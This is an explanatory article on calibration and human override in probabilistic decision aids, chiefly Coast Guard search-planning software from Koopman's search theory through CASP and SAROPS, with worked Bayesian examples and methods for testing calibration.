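# Calibration and human override in life-or-death decision aids

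## What is a probabilistic decision aid, and what counts as overriding one?

A probabilistic decision aid is software that gives a person, called the operator, a probability, or a ranking or plan derived from probabilities, and leaves the decision to them. Coastguards use such aids to choose where to look for people lost at sea. Dispatchers, doctors, social workers and weather forecasters use them for other life-or-death decisions.

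Suppose a fisherman in a small open boat is overdue, and a search planner has one helicopter to send. The software gives a 70% probability that he is in the northern part of the search area and 30% that he is in the southern part, so its plan sends the helicopter north. But the fisherman's brother has just told the planner that the man nearly always fishes off a reef to the south, and nobody has entered that in the software. The brother's remark is private information, meaning relevant evidence that the operator has and the aid does not. The planner therefore doubts the 70%. Whether the planner should act on that doubt depends on how well the aid's earlier probabilities have matched outcomes, how reliable the brother's account is, and what exactly the planner is disputing.

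Search planning has the most explicit theory of any field that uses these tools. The software combines reports of where someone was last seen with models of wind and current to produce a probability map, which gives the probability that the missing person is in each cell of the search area. The search mission coordinator, the official in charge of the case, may read the map alongside a survival-time prediction, which estimates how long a person can live in the water based on their build, their clothing and the water temperature. On emergency calls, cardiac-arrest detection software analyses the conversation as it happens and alerts the dispatcher when the patient's heart has probably stopped. Hospitals run clinical risk alerts, which use patients' records to estimate their chance of deteriorating soon. Some child-protection agencies give the staff who screen incoming reports a score for the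 risk to the child. Storm forecasters use models that assign probabilities to a storm's track and strength, and then decide what warning to issue.

NC State News (2026), in *New Tool Helps Responders ID Highest-Risk Areas for Post-Hurricane Rescue Efforts*, describes a more recent tool, built by researchers at North Carolina State University, that ranks census tracts (small areas the US census uses for its statistics) by how likely residents are to need rescue after a hurricane. The model combines census data on who would have had trouble leaving with flood-insurance data on where flooding is likely. The researchers intend it for the first 48 to 72 hours, when crews arrive from all over the country knowing very little. Ben Rachunok, one of the researchers, expects responders to search every area eventually, so the ranking helps them decide where to go first.

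### Calibration and discrimination

One search cannot show whether the planner's 70% was a good figure; testing that takes many cases. If the fisherman turns up in the south, the aid's 30% for the south may still have been right, because events with a 30% chance happen about three times in ten. Calibration is how closely an aid's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an aid is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% probability will happen. Discrimination is how well the aid gives higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not.

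An aid can be well calibrated without separating high-risk patients from low-risk ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of a ward's 100 patients deteriorate overnight. A "base-rate" aid gives every patient the overall frequency, 30%. It is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help a nurse who has time to check only ten patients choose which ten. A "sorting" aid gives 60% to 40 of the patients, of whom 24 deteriorate, and 10% to the other 60, of whom 6 deteriorate. It is calibrated and also separates the patients by risk. An "overstating" aid identifies the same two groups but gives them 90% and 40%. It would serve the nurse as well as the sorting aid does, because it ranks the patients in the same order. But a doctor deciding whether the risk to a patient in the higher group justifies a dangerous treatment would be relying on a figure of 90% when the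 true one is 60%.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case where the event happened has a higher score than a randomly chosen case where it did not, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

Leavitt (2025), in *Human-Centered Machine Learning for Interpretable Disaster Response Strategies*, reports such a figure for what appears to be an earlier version of the hurricane tool, so the 2026 model may do better or worse. Leavitt, a US Coast Guard officer, used rescue requests that the Cajun Navy, a volunteer group with its own boats, collected when Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in 2017. Of 1,165 census tracts, 513 had at least one request. The best of twelve kinds of model was a random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision trees. In repeated tests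 on tracts held back from training, it reached an AUC of 0.695 and classified about 65% of tracts correctly. A model that predicted "no requests" everywhere would be right a little over 55% of the time, which makes 65% look like a small improvement, but Leavitt points out that following such a model would mean not searching.

The AUC is the more informative number here. Given one tract with a request and one without, the model would rank them correctly about seven times in ten, which is a modest but real help to someone choosing where to send the first boats. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Responders care about who needs rescue, but the data record only requests, so a tract whose residents needed rescue but called somebody else, or could not call, was recorded as having no request.

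### The Brier score

Forecasters often judge both qualities together with a score that Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950. In the form now common, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better. Take three emergency calls, again invented, for which an aid puts the probability of cardiac arrest at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Only the first patient turns out to be in arrest:

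((0.9 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)²) / 3 = (0.01 + 0.36 + 0.04) / 3 ≈ 0.137

Nearly all of the penalty comes from the call at 0.6. Assigning every call the base rate of one in three would have given a worse score, about 0.222, so the aid improved its score by distinguishing between the calls.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten real rain forecasts in the same way. It rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier added the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his scores are twice today's.) He also warned that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities isn't enough to show that forecasts are useful, because one also has to know how often the forecaster gives a probability near 0 or 1.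 In a longer series of 85 forecasts, the stated probabilities seemed related to how often it rained, but the forecaster's scale needed adjusting.

Brier's aim was a score that a forecaster could not play. The algebra is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is p but states q. The score that the forecaster should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. This applies to people as well as software, so if an operator regularly replaces the aid's figures with different ones, both sets can be scored on the same scale after enough cases.

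A single score does mix the two qualities, as the ward shows:

| Aid on the invented ward | Calibrated? | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate: 30% for everyone | Yes | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Sorting: 60% or 10% | Yes | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Overstating: 90% or 40% | No | 0.79 | 0.24 |

The overstating aid has the worst Brier score, although the nurse would much prefer it to the base-rate aid. The score also depends on how common the event is, so a hospital cannot fairly compare its score with that of a hospital whose patients are less ill.

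### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, namely how far the operator's decision follows the aid. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on human decisions with AI advice, distinguishes the two because either can occur without the other. A planner may distrust a map but follow it because there is no other map and no time. Another may think highly of the software but depart from it tonight because of what the brother said. Trust does influence behaviour, and *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard earlier treatment, says it matters most when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely. But planners' high trust scores on a questionnaire don't show what they do with a particular plan.

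Reliance also comes in degrees, as Lee and See observe. A planner with a lifeboat as well as a helicopter could send one north and the other south.

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. How often an operator agrees with the aid measures neither. Someone who accepts everything from an aid that is right 95 times in 100 will also be right 95 times, but will have accepted all five errors. Raees and Papangelis describe such users as merely complying. They argue that appropriate reliance requires the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

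These definitions fit an alarm or a diagnosis, which turns out right or wrong, better than they fit a probability. An estimate of "70% north" is not wrong just because the fisherman is found in the south. A reviewer who goes by the outcome alone would call a planner over-reliant for sending the helicopter north and finding nothing, even if 70% was the best estimate anyone could have made that night. It is fairer to judge the advice by the evidence available at the time, or to check over many cases whether the operator did better by departing from the aid's proposals than by following them.

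Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, instead of checking other evidence. It is only one cause of over-reliance, since an operator can check everything carefully and still accept a bad figure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how automation bias led people using older automated systems, in aviation and in monitoring tasks, to act on incorrect advice and to overlook problems that the system had not flagged. Human-factors researchers call these errors of commission and omission, respectively.

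With a probabilistic aid, a person can make an omission error by treating the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. Suppose a dispatcher hears that the patient is making odd gasping sounds, a known sign of cardiac arrest, but sees no alert on the screen and moves on to the next question. The absence of an alert means only that the probability was below the threshold somebody chose. If that threshold is 50%, a patient with a 40% chance of being in cardiac arrest produces no alert.

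### Three points of intervention

The planner who doubts the 70% can act on the doubt at the inputs, at the stated probability, or at the action.

Intervening at the inputs means giving the software the brother's account and running it again. Search tools let a planner enter several accounts of what happened and give each a scenario weight, the probability that the account is true in the planner's judgment. Suppose the reef account gives only a 10% chance of finding the boat in the north, and the planner weights it equally with the original account. The probability for the north is now 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. The result still uses everything the software computed about wind and current.

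The planner could instead leave the inputs alone, cross out 70% and write 40%. The figure is the same, but the record contains no reason for it. The planner also has to spread the 30 points taken from the north over the southern cells by eye, whereas the software would have done so according to drift.

Or the planner could leave the 70% on the screen and send the helicopter south.

An override is an operator's decision to act against the aid's output or to replace it. Writing in a new probability is an override, and so is sending the helicopter against the plan. Entering the brother's account is ordinary use of the software if the planner then follows the new map. The distinction is less clear when a planner keeps adjusting the weights until the map shows what the planner already believed. An auditor comparing the final plan with the helicopter's track would count no override, even though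 the planner's opinion had effectively replaced the aid's output.

A planner can send the helicopter south without doubting the map's 70% for the north. Suppose fog in the north gives a crew flying over the boat only a 20% chance of seeing it, compared with 80% in the clear south. The chance of finding the fisherman is then 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% in the north and 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% in the south, so a planner who fully accepts the map should choose the south. With data on the fog, the software might well have recommended the same.

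The harm that each kind of error would do can also separate belief from action. A dispatcher who accepts that a patient has only a 20% chance of being in cardiac arrest may still tell the caller to start chest compressions, because delay is much worse for a patient in arrest than needless compressions are for one who is not. The decision threshold is the probability above which acting is better than not acting, given the harm from each kind of error, and it can be far below 50%. Leavitt made a similar judgement when choosing among models for the hurricane tool, giving particular weight to avoiding missed tracts, where people would need help but nobody would expect them to. A high probability does not always call for action either. A child-protection worker may believe a high risk score but open no new investigation because a colleague is already visiting the family every week.

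People who disagree about the 70% can check the aid's past forecasts and how reliable the brother is. Perfect calibration would not settle a disagreement about where to fly, which may depend on fog, fuel or the consequences of being late. Many logs could record both kinds of disagreement as "operator departed from plan", and anyone who later counted those entries as rejections of good advice would classify the planner who avoided the fog as under-relying on the aid.

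## How does a search-planning tool work, and where does human judgement enter it?

A search-planning tool works out where the missing person could be and how to divide the available aircraft and boats among those places. The mathematics for both tasks came from the US Navy's hunt for German submarines in the Second World War. Much of the input is still opinion, and a planner considering overriding the result needs to know how much of it already reflects the planner's own opinion.

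### Koopman's theory

Work on search theory began in 1942 in the Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group. The mathematician Bernard Koopman joined in 1943, and his report *Search and Screening* (1946) laid the foundations of the subject. *Review of Search Theory* (Frost and Stone, 2001), a history and critique written for the US Coast Guard, describes the problem as Koopman defined it. The planner has a probability distribution for the object's location and a limited amount of search effort. The planner also needs the probability of detection, the chance that a given search of an area finds the object if it is there. For each cell searched, the planner multiplies the probability that the object is there by the probability of detection. The sum of these products is the probability of success, the chance that the search finds the object. The planner aims to place the effort where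 it makes this probability as high as possible.

Koopman measured a sensor by its sweep width. Imagine a sensor that sees everything within a fixed distance on either side of its track and nothing beyond. The sweep width of a real sensor is the width of the strip such an ideal one would need in order to find as many objects, on average, as the real one does. If an aircraft with sweep width W flies at speed v for time t inside an area A, the probability of detection is roughly

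1 − e^(−Wvt/A)

If an aircraft with a sweep width of one nautical mile flies at 120 knots for two hours, it effectively sweeps 240 square nautical miles. If the search area is the same size, the probability of detection is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. Another two hours over the same water raises it to 86%. The second sortie takes as long as the first but adds only 23 percentage points, because the crew spends much of it searching water they have already covered. Because of these diminishing returns, a planner should eventually move on from the most likely place.

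### A search of two cells

Return to the fisherman, with a probability of 0.7 for the north and 0.3 for the south, and ignore drift for the moment. A helicopter searches the north with a probability of detection of 0.8 and finds nothing. Either he was in the north and the crew missed him, which had a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, or he was in the south, which had a probability of 0.30. Those add up to 0.44. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides each by the total:

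north: 0.14 / 0.44 ≈ 0.32

south: 0.30 / 0.44 ≈ 0.68

The probability for the south has more than doubled, although nobody has looked there. The size of the change depends heavily on the 0.8 chance of seeing him. If the crew's real chance was only 0.4, the same failed search leaves the north at 0.42 / 0.72, or 58%, and the helicopter should search the north again.

Frost and Stone do the same calculation on a map of 30 cells from the Coast Guard's older software. A search of the most promising cells, with a probability of detection of 0.78, had a 40% probability of success. After it failed, the probability for the most likely cell fell from 7.8% to 2.9%, while that for an unsearched cell rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, making it the most likely.

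Deciding how to spend the effort in the first place takes one more step. Measure effort so that x units in a cell give a probability of detection of 1 − e^(−x). The first sliver of effort in the north then adds to the probability of success at a rate of 0.7, against 0.3 in the south, so it should go north. As effort builds up there, the rate falls to 0.7e^(−x). It reaches 0.3 when

x = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

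Until then, the planner should put every unit of effort in the north. After that, the two cells are equally good, and the planner should split any further effort equally. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, gives the general form of this result: the first ln(p/(1 − p)) units of effort go to the more likely cell, where p is that cell's probability, and the rest is split equally. Here is what four ways of dividing the effort would achieve.

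| Division of effort | Probability of success with 0.5 units | With 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| All in the north | 27.5% | 60.5% |
| Half in each cell | 22.1% | 63.2% |
| In proportion to probability (70:30) | 24.9% | 66.3% |
| Optimal | 27.5% | 66.3% |

Many people would instinctively divide search effort among areas in proportion to the probability that the target is in each one. This is almost optimal with two units of effort, but it loses nearly a tenth of the achievable chance of success when effort is scarce. The optimal plan also gives the best possible chance of success at every point in the search, so a crew that has to go home early because of fog would not have done better with a different plan.

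After 0.85 units of fruitless effort in the north, the probability is 50% in each cell. Koopman found that probabilities even out in the same way on a continuous map. When the probability follows a bell-shaped curve around one point, the best plan searches hardest at the centre, less hard further out, and not at all beyond a certain radius. If that search fails, all positions within the radius are equally likely.

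The optimal plan maximises the probability of success according to the map. Hong contrasts this with the true probability of detection, which depends on where the object really is. With two units of effort, the optimal plan has a 76% chance of finding the fisherman if he is in the north and a 44% chance if he is in the south. The 66% in the table is the average of the two, weighted by the planner's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Another plan could easily have a higher true probability of detection, but nobody could choose the plan that maximises it without already knowing where he is. Hong therefore calls that problem unsolvable and does not count it against the theory.

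### The manual method and its modifications

The Coast Guard's first search and rescue manual, in 1957, turned Koopman's theory into a method planners could use with a pencil and a chart. The planner estimated a single most likely position, called the datum, from the last known position, the wind and the current. The method assumed a bell-shaped distribution around the datum and described its spread by the probable error, the radius of the circle that holds half the possible positions. The planner then drew a square around the datum, extending 1.1 times the probable error in each direction, and sent aircraft to search it in parallel lines. After each failed search, the planner enlarged the square, raising the multiplier to 1.6, then 2.0, 2.3 and 2.5.

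The explanation for those multipliers was either never written down or has been lost, so Frost and Stone had to reconstruct it. They found that a multiplier of 1.1 for the first square gives a probability of success of about 51% and is very nearly the best use of the effort it takes. They judged the method brilliant for its time, but it depended entirely on a single bell-shaped probability distribution.

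Real cases often didn't look like that. A life raft may or may not have a drogue out, a sea anchor that slows its drift, and its position can differ by many miles as a result. A 1967 amendment to the manual handled this with a technique called Min/Max. The planner worked out one datum for a raft with a drogue and one for a raft without, and drew a probable-error circle around each. The planner then drew a larger circle around both and used its radius as the new probable error.

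That last step is the mistake, because the large circle must hold well over half of the possible positions. Each small circle already holds half the positions possible under its own assumption, and the large one encloses both, along with the water between and beside them. The method treated the large circle as holding exactly half, then multiplied its radius by 1.1 or more. The resulting square included a lot of water where the raft was very unlikely to be, and the aircraft had to search all of it.

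Min/Max was the worst of several "field modifications", as Frost and Stone call them, that were made after 1963 and were inconsistent with the underlying theory. When aircraft could cover less or more than the recommended square, planners used the mid-point compromise, which according to the review was not always an improvement. By 1991 the Coast Guard was also applying Min/Max to leeway divergence, the tendency of a drifting object to move to one side of the downwind direction. In one worked case it implied an average drift of 1.5 knots with a probable error of 1.39 knots, or 92% of the drift, when the planner had assumed an error of 30%.

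Frost and Stone concede that for rafts Min/Max may have done roughly the right thing for the wrong reasons. In 1986, after comparisons with drifting objects tracked by satellite, the Coast Guard raised its allowance for drift error from an eighth of the distance drifted to three-tenths. With errors that large, the two small circles for the raft overlap, and the big circle around them is not much larger than it should be. Lawrence Stone was not a disinterested party in the review's call for new simulation software, because he worked for Metron, the company that went on to build the core of the Coast Guard's next system. The objection to the big circle is geometric, though, and does not depend on who makes it.

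The people who introduced Min/Max were experienced and had noticed a real gap in the method, but Frost and Stone think they probably did not know the statistical assumptions it rested on. This is plausible, because the manuals gave "almost no hint" of the science behind them. That description comes from the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), which tried to explain the science to planners forty years late. In the first section's terms, the people who introduced Min/Max overrode the whole method, and every planner who later followed the manual inherited the override without making that decision themselves.

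Computerizing the manual method made some of this worse. The written instructions were vague in places so that planners could use their experience, for instance by breaking a long drift into short stretches when the wind changed. Frost and Stone tested one Coast Guard program, the Automated Manual Solution, on a case with no current and a wind that reversed direction halfway through. The program averaged the winds to zero, calculated that a life raft would hardly move, and recommended a tiny search area. It produced a much larger and more sensible area when the same weather was entered as two separate periods, but the user had to know to enter it that way.

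### The Scorpion and CASP

Mathematicians had meanwhile found a way to plan searches without assuming that the probabilities formed a single hill. In May 1968 the US nuclear submarine *Scorpion* disappeared in the Atlantic. John Craven, who led the analysis for the search, and Frank Andrews, a retired submarine captain, gave the mathematician Henry Richardson various scenarios for the loss, which he turned into a probability map. INFORMS's *Search Theory* (2017), a profile of Stone, recounts how he flew out the next evening to join the search ship near the Azores and spent seven weeks at sea, using a slide rule and a small desk calculator to advise on where to look.

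*Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpions* (Richardson and Stone, 1971) describes the procedure. The mathematicians took nine scenarios, and a "credibility weight" for each, from other people. A computer simulated many possible positions under each scenario and combined them into a probability map according to the weights. Analysts on the ship then revised the map as searches of parts of the seabed found nothing. The ship eventually found the wreck within 260 yards of the cell with the highest probability on the original map.

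This search is a famous success, but a single success can't show that the weights were right. The map was good, and the wreck lay almost next to its best cell, but the search still lasted until October. INFORMS attributes this to poor sensors and the team's trouble steering the sensor sled.

The weights were opinions about an event that had happened once. Koopman himself objected to using subjective probabilities this way. In the INFORMS profile, Stone replies that the theory is hard to apply without them. The profile goes further and calls it impossible, because a planner with enough data to do without opinion would hardly have a search problem. That seems right for a submarine, but less obviously so for fishing boats, which go missing often enough for a coastguard to keep records of where they turn up.

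Richardson's company began adapting the method for the Coast Guard in 1970. Its program, Computer-Assisted Search Planning (CASP), went into service in 1974 on a computer that was already obsolete, and planners used it by teletype. *Early maritime applications of particle filtering* (Richardson, Stone and colleagues, 2003) explains that CASP represented the missing boat as a large number of simulated boats, now called particles, each with a latitude, a longitude and a weight. The planner could scatter them around a reported position, spread them evenly over a fishing ground, or use the boat's intended route if somebody had left one. The program moved the particles with the wind and current, and reduced the weights of those in areas that had been searched without success. Because a cloud of particles can take any shape, planners didn't have to use a single circle to cover both the raft with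 a drogue and the raft without one.

The best evidence that this kind of planning finds more comes from a related system the Navy used against Soviet submarines in the late 1970s. For a while, some staff planned searches with the computer and others by hand. On one definition of success, 73% of 48 computer-planned searches succeeded, against 32% of 157 manual ones. The computer-planned searches also did much better on the other definitions that Frost and Stone report. Operators chose which method to use, so the two groups of searches may have differed in other ways, but the analysts found that operators tended to use the computer for the hard cases. Searching for submarines differs from searching for people in the water, and the system's own developers were involved in the comparison, but it is difficult to attribute such a large gap to these limitations alone.

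### Inside SAROPS

In January 2007, the Coast Guard replaced CASP with the Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System (SAROPS). In *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System*, Kratzke, Stone and Frost describe how it worked as of 2010.

The planner first sorts what is known into scenarios, each a consistent story of what may have happened. A scenario can begin from a last known position, an area, or a voyage through a series of places. The planner gives each scenario a weight, and the weights must add up to 1. SAROPS then creates the same number of particles for every scenario (2,500, 5,000 or 10,000), so each particle in an unlikely scenario carries less weight than one in a likely scenario.

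By default, the program assumes a boat was equally likely to get into trouble at any moment of its voyage. The planner can mark a hazard, such as a stretch of rough water, and give it an intensity of 1, 3, 5 or 10, which multiplies the chance of trouble per hour inside it. In an invented ten-hour trip with two hours spent crossing a sandbar, the chance that the trouble happened on the bar is 20% if no hazard is marked. At intensity 5 it rises to (2 × 5) / (8 + 2 × 5), or 56%, and at intensity 10 to 71%. The planner's choice of intensity can therefore change the map substantially.

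Each particle also needs an object type, because a person in the water and a life raft drift differently. The planner sets the probability of each type for each scenario. Both move with the current at its full speed. The wind moves a person in the water only a little but can push a raft a long way, and not always straight downwind, so the program makes each particle drift to the left or right of the downwind direction and switch sides at random times. It also adds random errors to the wind and current at every step, since nobody knows either exactly. Errors close together in time are correlated, and the correlation falls by half over an hour.

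When an aircraft has searched and found nothing, SAROPS calculates how close the aircraft came to each particle on each straight leg of its track. A lateral range curve gives the probability of detecting an object at that distance, with different curves for different aircraft, objects and sea conditions. (CASP was cruder. It applied the same probability of detection to every particle inside the searched rectangle and zero to a particle just outside.) SAROPS then multiplies the chances of failure. If an aircraft passes a particle twice, with a 50% chance of detection on the first leg and 20% on the second, the chance that it misses both times is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. If a second aircraft had a 25% chance of detection, the chance that both aircraft miss is 0.4 × 0.75 = 30%.

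The multiplication is correct only if the passes are independent. If the man's dark clothing hid him on the first leg, it may well hide him on the second too, and then the real chance of missing him is more than 40%.

After a failed search, SAROPS repeats the two-cell calculation for thousands of particles. It multiplies each particle's weight by the chance that the search would have missed it, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. A particle that the aircraft flew directly over loses nearly all its weight, while one that it never approached gains weight. Because a raft is easier to see than a swimmer, a failed search also shifts probability from rafts to swimmers.

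The last part of the program, the Planner, recommends where to search next. It assigns each aircraft or vessel a rectangle to cover in parallel lines, and it does not let the rectangles of two aircraft overlap. It assumes that a crew spends only 85% of its time on the search lines and the rest investigating sightings and manoeuvring. Rectangles are a compromise between the ideal search plan and what a crew can fly, but they lose little in simple cases. For a single bell-shaped hill and an object that stays still, Frost and Stone report that the best rectangle comes within 3% of Koopman's ideal. The program keeps shifting and resizing the rectangles as long as the probability of success improves, and stops when time runs out or the user tells it to. It returns a local maximum, meaning that small changes would not improve the plan, though a quite different arrangement might.

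The Planner maximises the chance of finding the object, which does not always maximise the chance of saving someone. Suppose the fisherman is either in a raft, with a probability of 0.6, or in the water, with a probability of 0.4, and that the raft and a swimmer would have drifted to different areas. A search of the right area would detect the raft with a probability of 0.8 and a swimmer with a probability of 0.5. The first search therefore has a 48% chance of success if it is for the raft and 20% if it is for a swimmer, so the Planner would choose the raft. But a man in cold water may be dead by the second search, while a man in a raft can wait. If so, searching for the raft and then a swimmer gives a 48% chance of finding him alive, and the reverse order gives 20% + 48% = 68%. INFORMS describes the same conflict, and search theorists have had methods for handling it since 1981.

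### What a person sets

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Search and Rescue Optimal Planning System (SAROPS)*, a public summary of the software, says that user inputs generate the particles. The summary and the account by Kratzke and colleagues together provide a fairly complete list of those inputs.

| What a person sets | What it affects |
|---|---|
| The scenarios | Which accounts of the loss get any probability at all |
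| Positions, areas or routes, and times, with their uncertainties | Where and when the particles begin to drift |
| Scenario weights | How much of the total probability each account carries |
| Number of particles per scenario | How finely the program samples each account |
| Hazards: place, hours and intensity | Where on a voyage the trouble probably happened |
| Probabilities of each object type | How the particles drift and how easy they are to see |
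| Winds and currents, if the planner draws them in by hand | The direction and speed of drift |
| The searches already made and the conditions at the time | Which particles lose weight, and how much |
| The aircraft and vessels available, with arrival times, speeds, endurance and sensors | How much effort there is and what it can detect |
| When to stop the optimiser | Which plan it recommends |

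The designers also made choices, such as the 85% and the four hazard intensities, which the planner does not normally revisit. Other parts of the calculation depend little on anyone's judgement of the case. The Coast Guard has spent decades measuring how rafts drift and how far away crews can see them, and the weather data usually comes from a server.

Leaving out a scenario is the planner's most drastic choice. The update only multiplies weights, so an area that no particle enters has zero probability and stays at zero however many searches fail elsewhere. Hong proves that the optimal plan will eventually find a stationary object, given unlimited effort, but the proof requires that the object's true location had some probability at the start. If the planner gives a far-fetched account a weight of 0.02 instead of leaving it out, it can still become a serious possibility after a few searches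 fail elsewhere.

### A map that repeats the planner's opinion

Take the brother's reef account again, which gives the north 10% where the original account gives it 70%, and change nothing but its weight.

| Weight on the reef account | North | South | Where to search first, if detection is equally likely in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 42% | North |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% | South |
| 0.8 | 22% | 78% | South |

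Every row uses the same particles, wind and current. The recommendation changes from north to south when the weight passes one-third, and that weight is the planner's view of how far to trust the brother. Two planners who disagree about him will get different maps from the same software, though both maps will use the same coloured cells and look like the product of ten thousand simulated drifts.

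There is nothing wrong with the planner choosing this weight, since it has to come from somewhere, as long as the planner remembers that the map reflects that choice. The danger is in treating the map as a second opinion. Suppose a planner who gives the brother's account a weight of 0.5 sees "60% south" and thinks, "I suspected the south, and now the computer agrees." If the planner treats the map as independent evidence, the odds of 60 to 40 get multiplied by themselves, and 60% becomes 69% without any new information. A sighting of the boat would be new evidence, and so would the harbourmaster's account of where the man usually fished.

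Hong considers handling conflicting accounts differently, by working out the best plan for each one separately and then blending the plans in proportion to the weights. In his example, the blended plan has a better true chance of finding the object than the optimal plan for the combined map, because it puts more effort into the cell where the example happens to place the object. If the object were in the other cell, the blended plan would do worse. The planner's weights still determine how much effort each account gets.

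A failed search, unlike the map, tests the planner's opinion. Suppose the planner with a weight of 0.5 on the reef account sends the helicopter south, where the probability of detection is 0.8, and the crew finds nothing. The probability of that failure was 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76 under the original account, but only 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 under the reef account. The weight on the reef account therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.76), or 0.27, and the probability that the man is in the north rises to 77%. After the same failure, a planner who began with a weight of 0.8 still gives the reef account 0.60, but the north is now more likely on that planner's map too, at 59%. The planner who began at 0.2 searched the north first. All the maps may favour the same area by the second flight, but the first flight's destination depended on the planner's opinion of the brother, and a man in the sea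 may not live until the second.

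## Are the tools' probabilities calibrated, and how could anyone tell?

According to the planner's map, the best search using two units of effort has a 66% probability of finding the fisherman. The crew will either find him or not, and neither result can show whether 66% was right.

### Subjective and true detection probability

Hong calls the 66% a subjective detection probability because it depends on the planner's map. The plan puts 1.42 units in the north and 0.58 in the south, so its true detection probability is 76% if the man is in the north and 44% if he is in the south.

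The planner's 66% can still be well calibrated. If the map's 70% is sound, crews will find the man in 66% of a long series of similar searches, even though the true probability differs from 66% in each one.

A search plan with a lower chance of success according to the map can also have a higher true chance of finding the object. In one of Hong's examples, the map assigns a probability of two-thirds to the cell that actually contains the object. A rival plan divides the effort as if that probability were four-fifths. With two units of effort, the rival's chance of success according to the map is 63%, against 65% for the optimal plan, but its true chance is 82%, against 74%. An earlier paper, Hong's *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023), proves that, under mild conditions, for any map there is another map whose plan has a higher true detection probability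 at every moment.

The rival plan's win is less damaging than it sounds, because that plan concentrated more on the cell that happened to hold the object. If the object had been in the other cell, the rival plan would have had a 26% chance of finding it, against 48% for the optimal plan.

The gap also closes as the search goes on. For the fisherman, Hong's formulas give these figures:

| Total effort | Planner's figure | True figure if he is in the north | True figure if he is in the south |
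|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 66% | 76% | 44% |
| 4 units | 88% | 91% | 79% |
| 8 units | 98% | 99% | 97% |

Eight units is four times the original effort, and a man in the water may die before the searchers complete it. Hong's proof that the true figure approaches 100% also assumes that enough effort in the right cell would make detection certain. This assumption fails if, for example, the searchers are listening for a broken beacon.

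Hong's true figure is useful for studying plans but not for judging a planner, who must act without knowing the location. A fairer standard might be how often boats lost in this way end up in the north. Hong argues that no such frequency exists for a lost submarine or aircraft, because the same accident never happens twice under identical conditions. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, say the same about the crash they studied. The statistician Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, doubts this. Welsh argues that repetitions of any event, rare or common, are hypothetical, and that it is hard to call this crash unique when the analysts used nine earlier ones to build their map.

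Welsh has the better argument. Calibration requires a set of cases that somebody can reasonably count together. The cases don't have to be identical, and no two days on which a forecaster says "70% chance of rain" are the same. People can disagree about which cases belong in the set, and their choice may change whether the probabilities turn out to be calibrated.

### What a record of past searches can show

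Suppose a coastguard collects 100 searches in which the software gave one area a 70% probability, and the missing person was there in 70 of them. The standard error of that proportion is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way. The coastguard could easily have seen the same result if the true rate were 65% or 75%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 900 searches with stated probabilities close to 70%, and the coastguard may well change its software before it has that many.

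The record is also incomplete because it gives locations only for people who were found. Suppose a perfectly calibrated map gives the north a 70% probability in each of 100 searches, and 70 of the 100 missing people are there. Crews search the north harder, so they find 56 of the 70 people there (80%) but only 12 of the 30 in the south (40%). An auditor who looked only at those 68 people would conclude that people were in the north 82% of the time and that the map's 70% was too low.

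A map can have thousands of cells, so testing it one cell at a time wastes most of the information. A better method is to take the cell where each object was eventually found and add up the probability of every cell the map rated at least as likely, including that cell itself. If the maps are calibrated, the total is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, so half the objects should lie in the most likely cells that together hold 50% of the probability. Mostly low totals mean the maps spread the probability too widely, and mostly high totals mean they are overconfident.

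Scientists at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group used this test on their model for finding Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370, which vanished in 2014. They took six flights whose positions they knew, four by the same aircraft and two by others in the air on the night it disappeared. They thinned each flight's satellite records to resemble the few messages they had from MH370, choosing ten different sets of messages per flight to get 60 trials. The model's 85% region contained the flight's true final position in all 60, whereas a calibrated model should have missed about nine times. The scientists concluded that the model was slightly too cautious, which they preferred to a narrower map that might leave the aircraft out.

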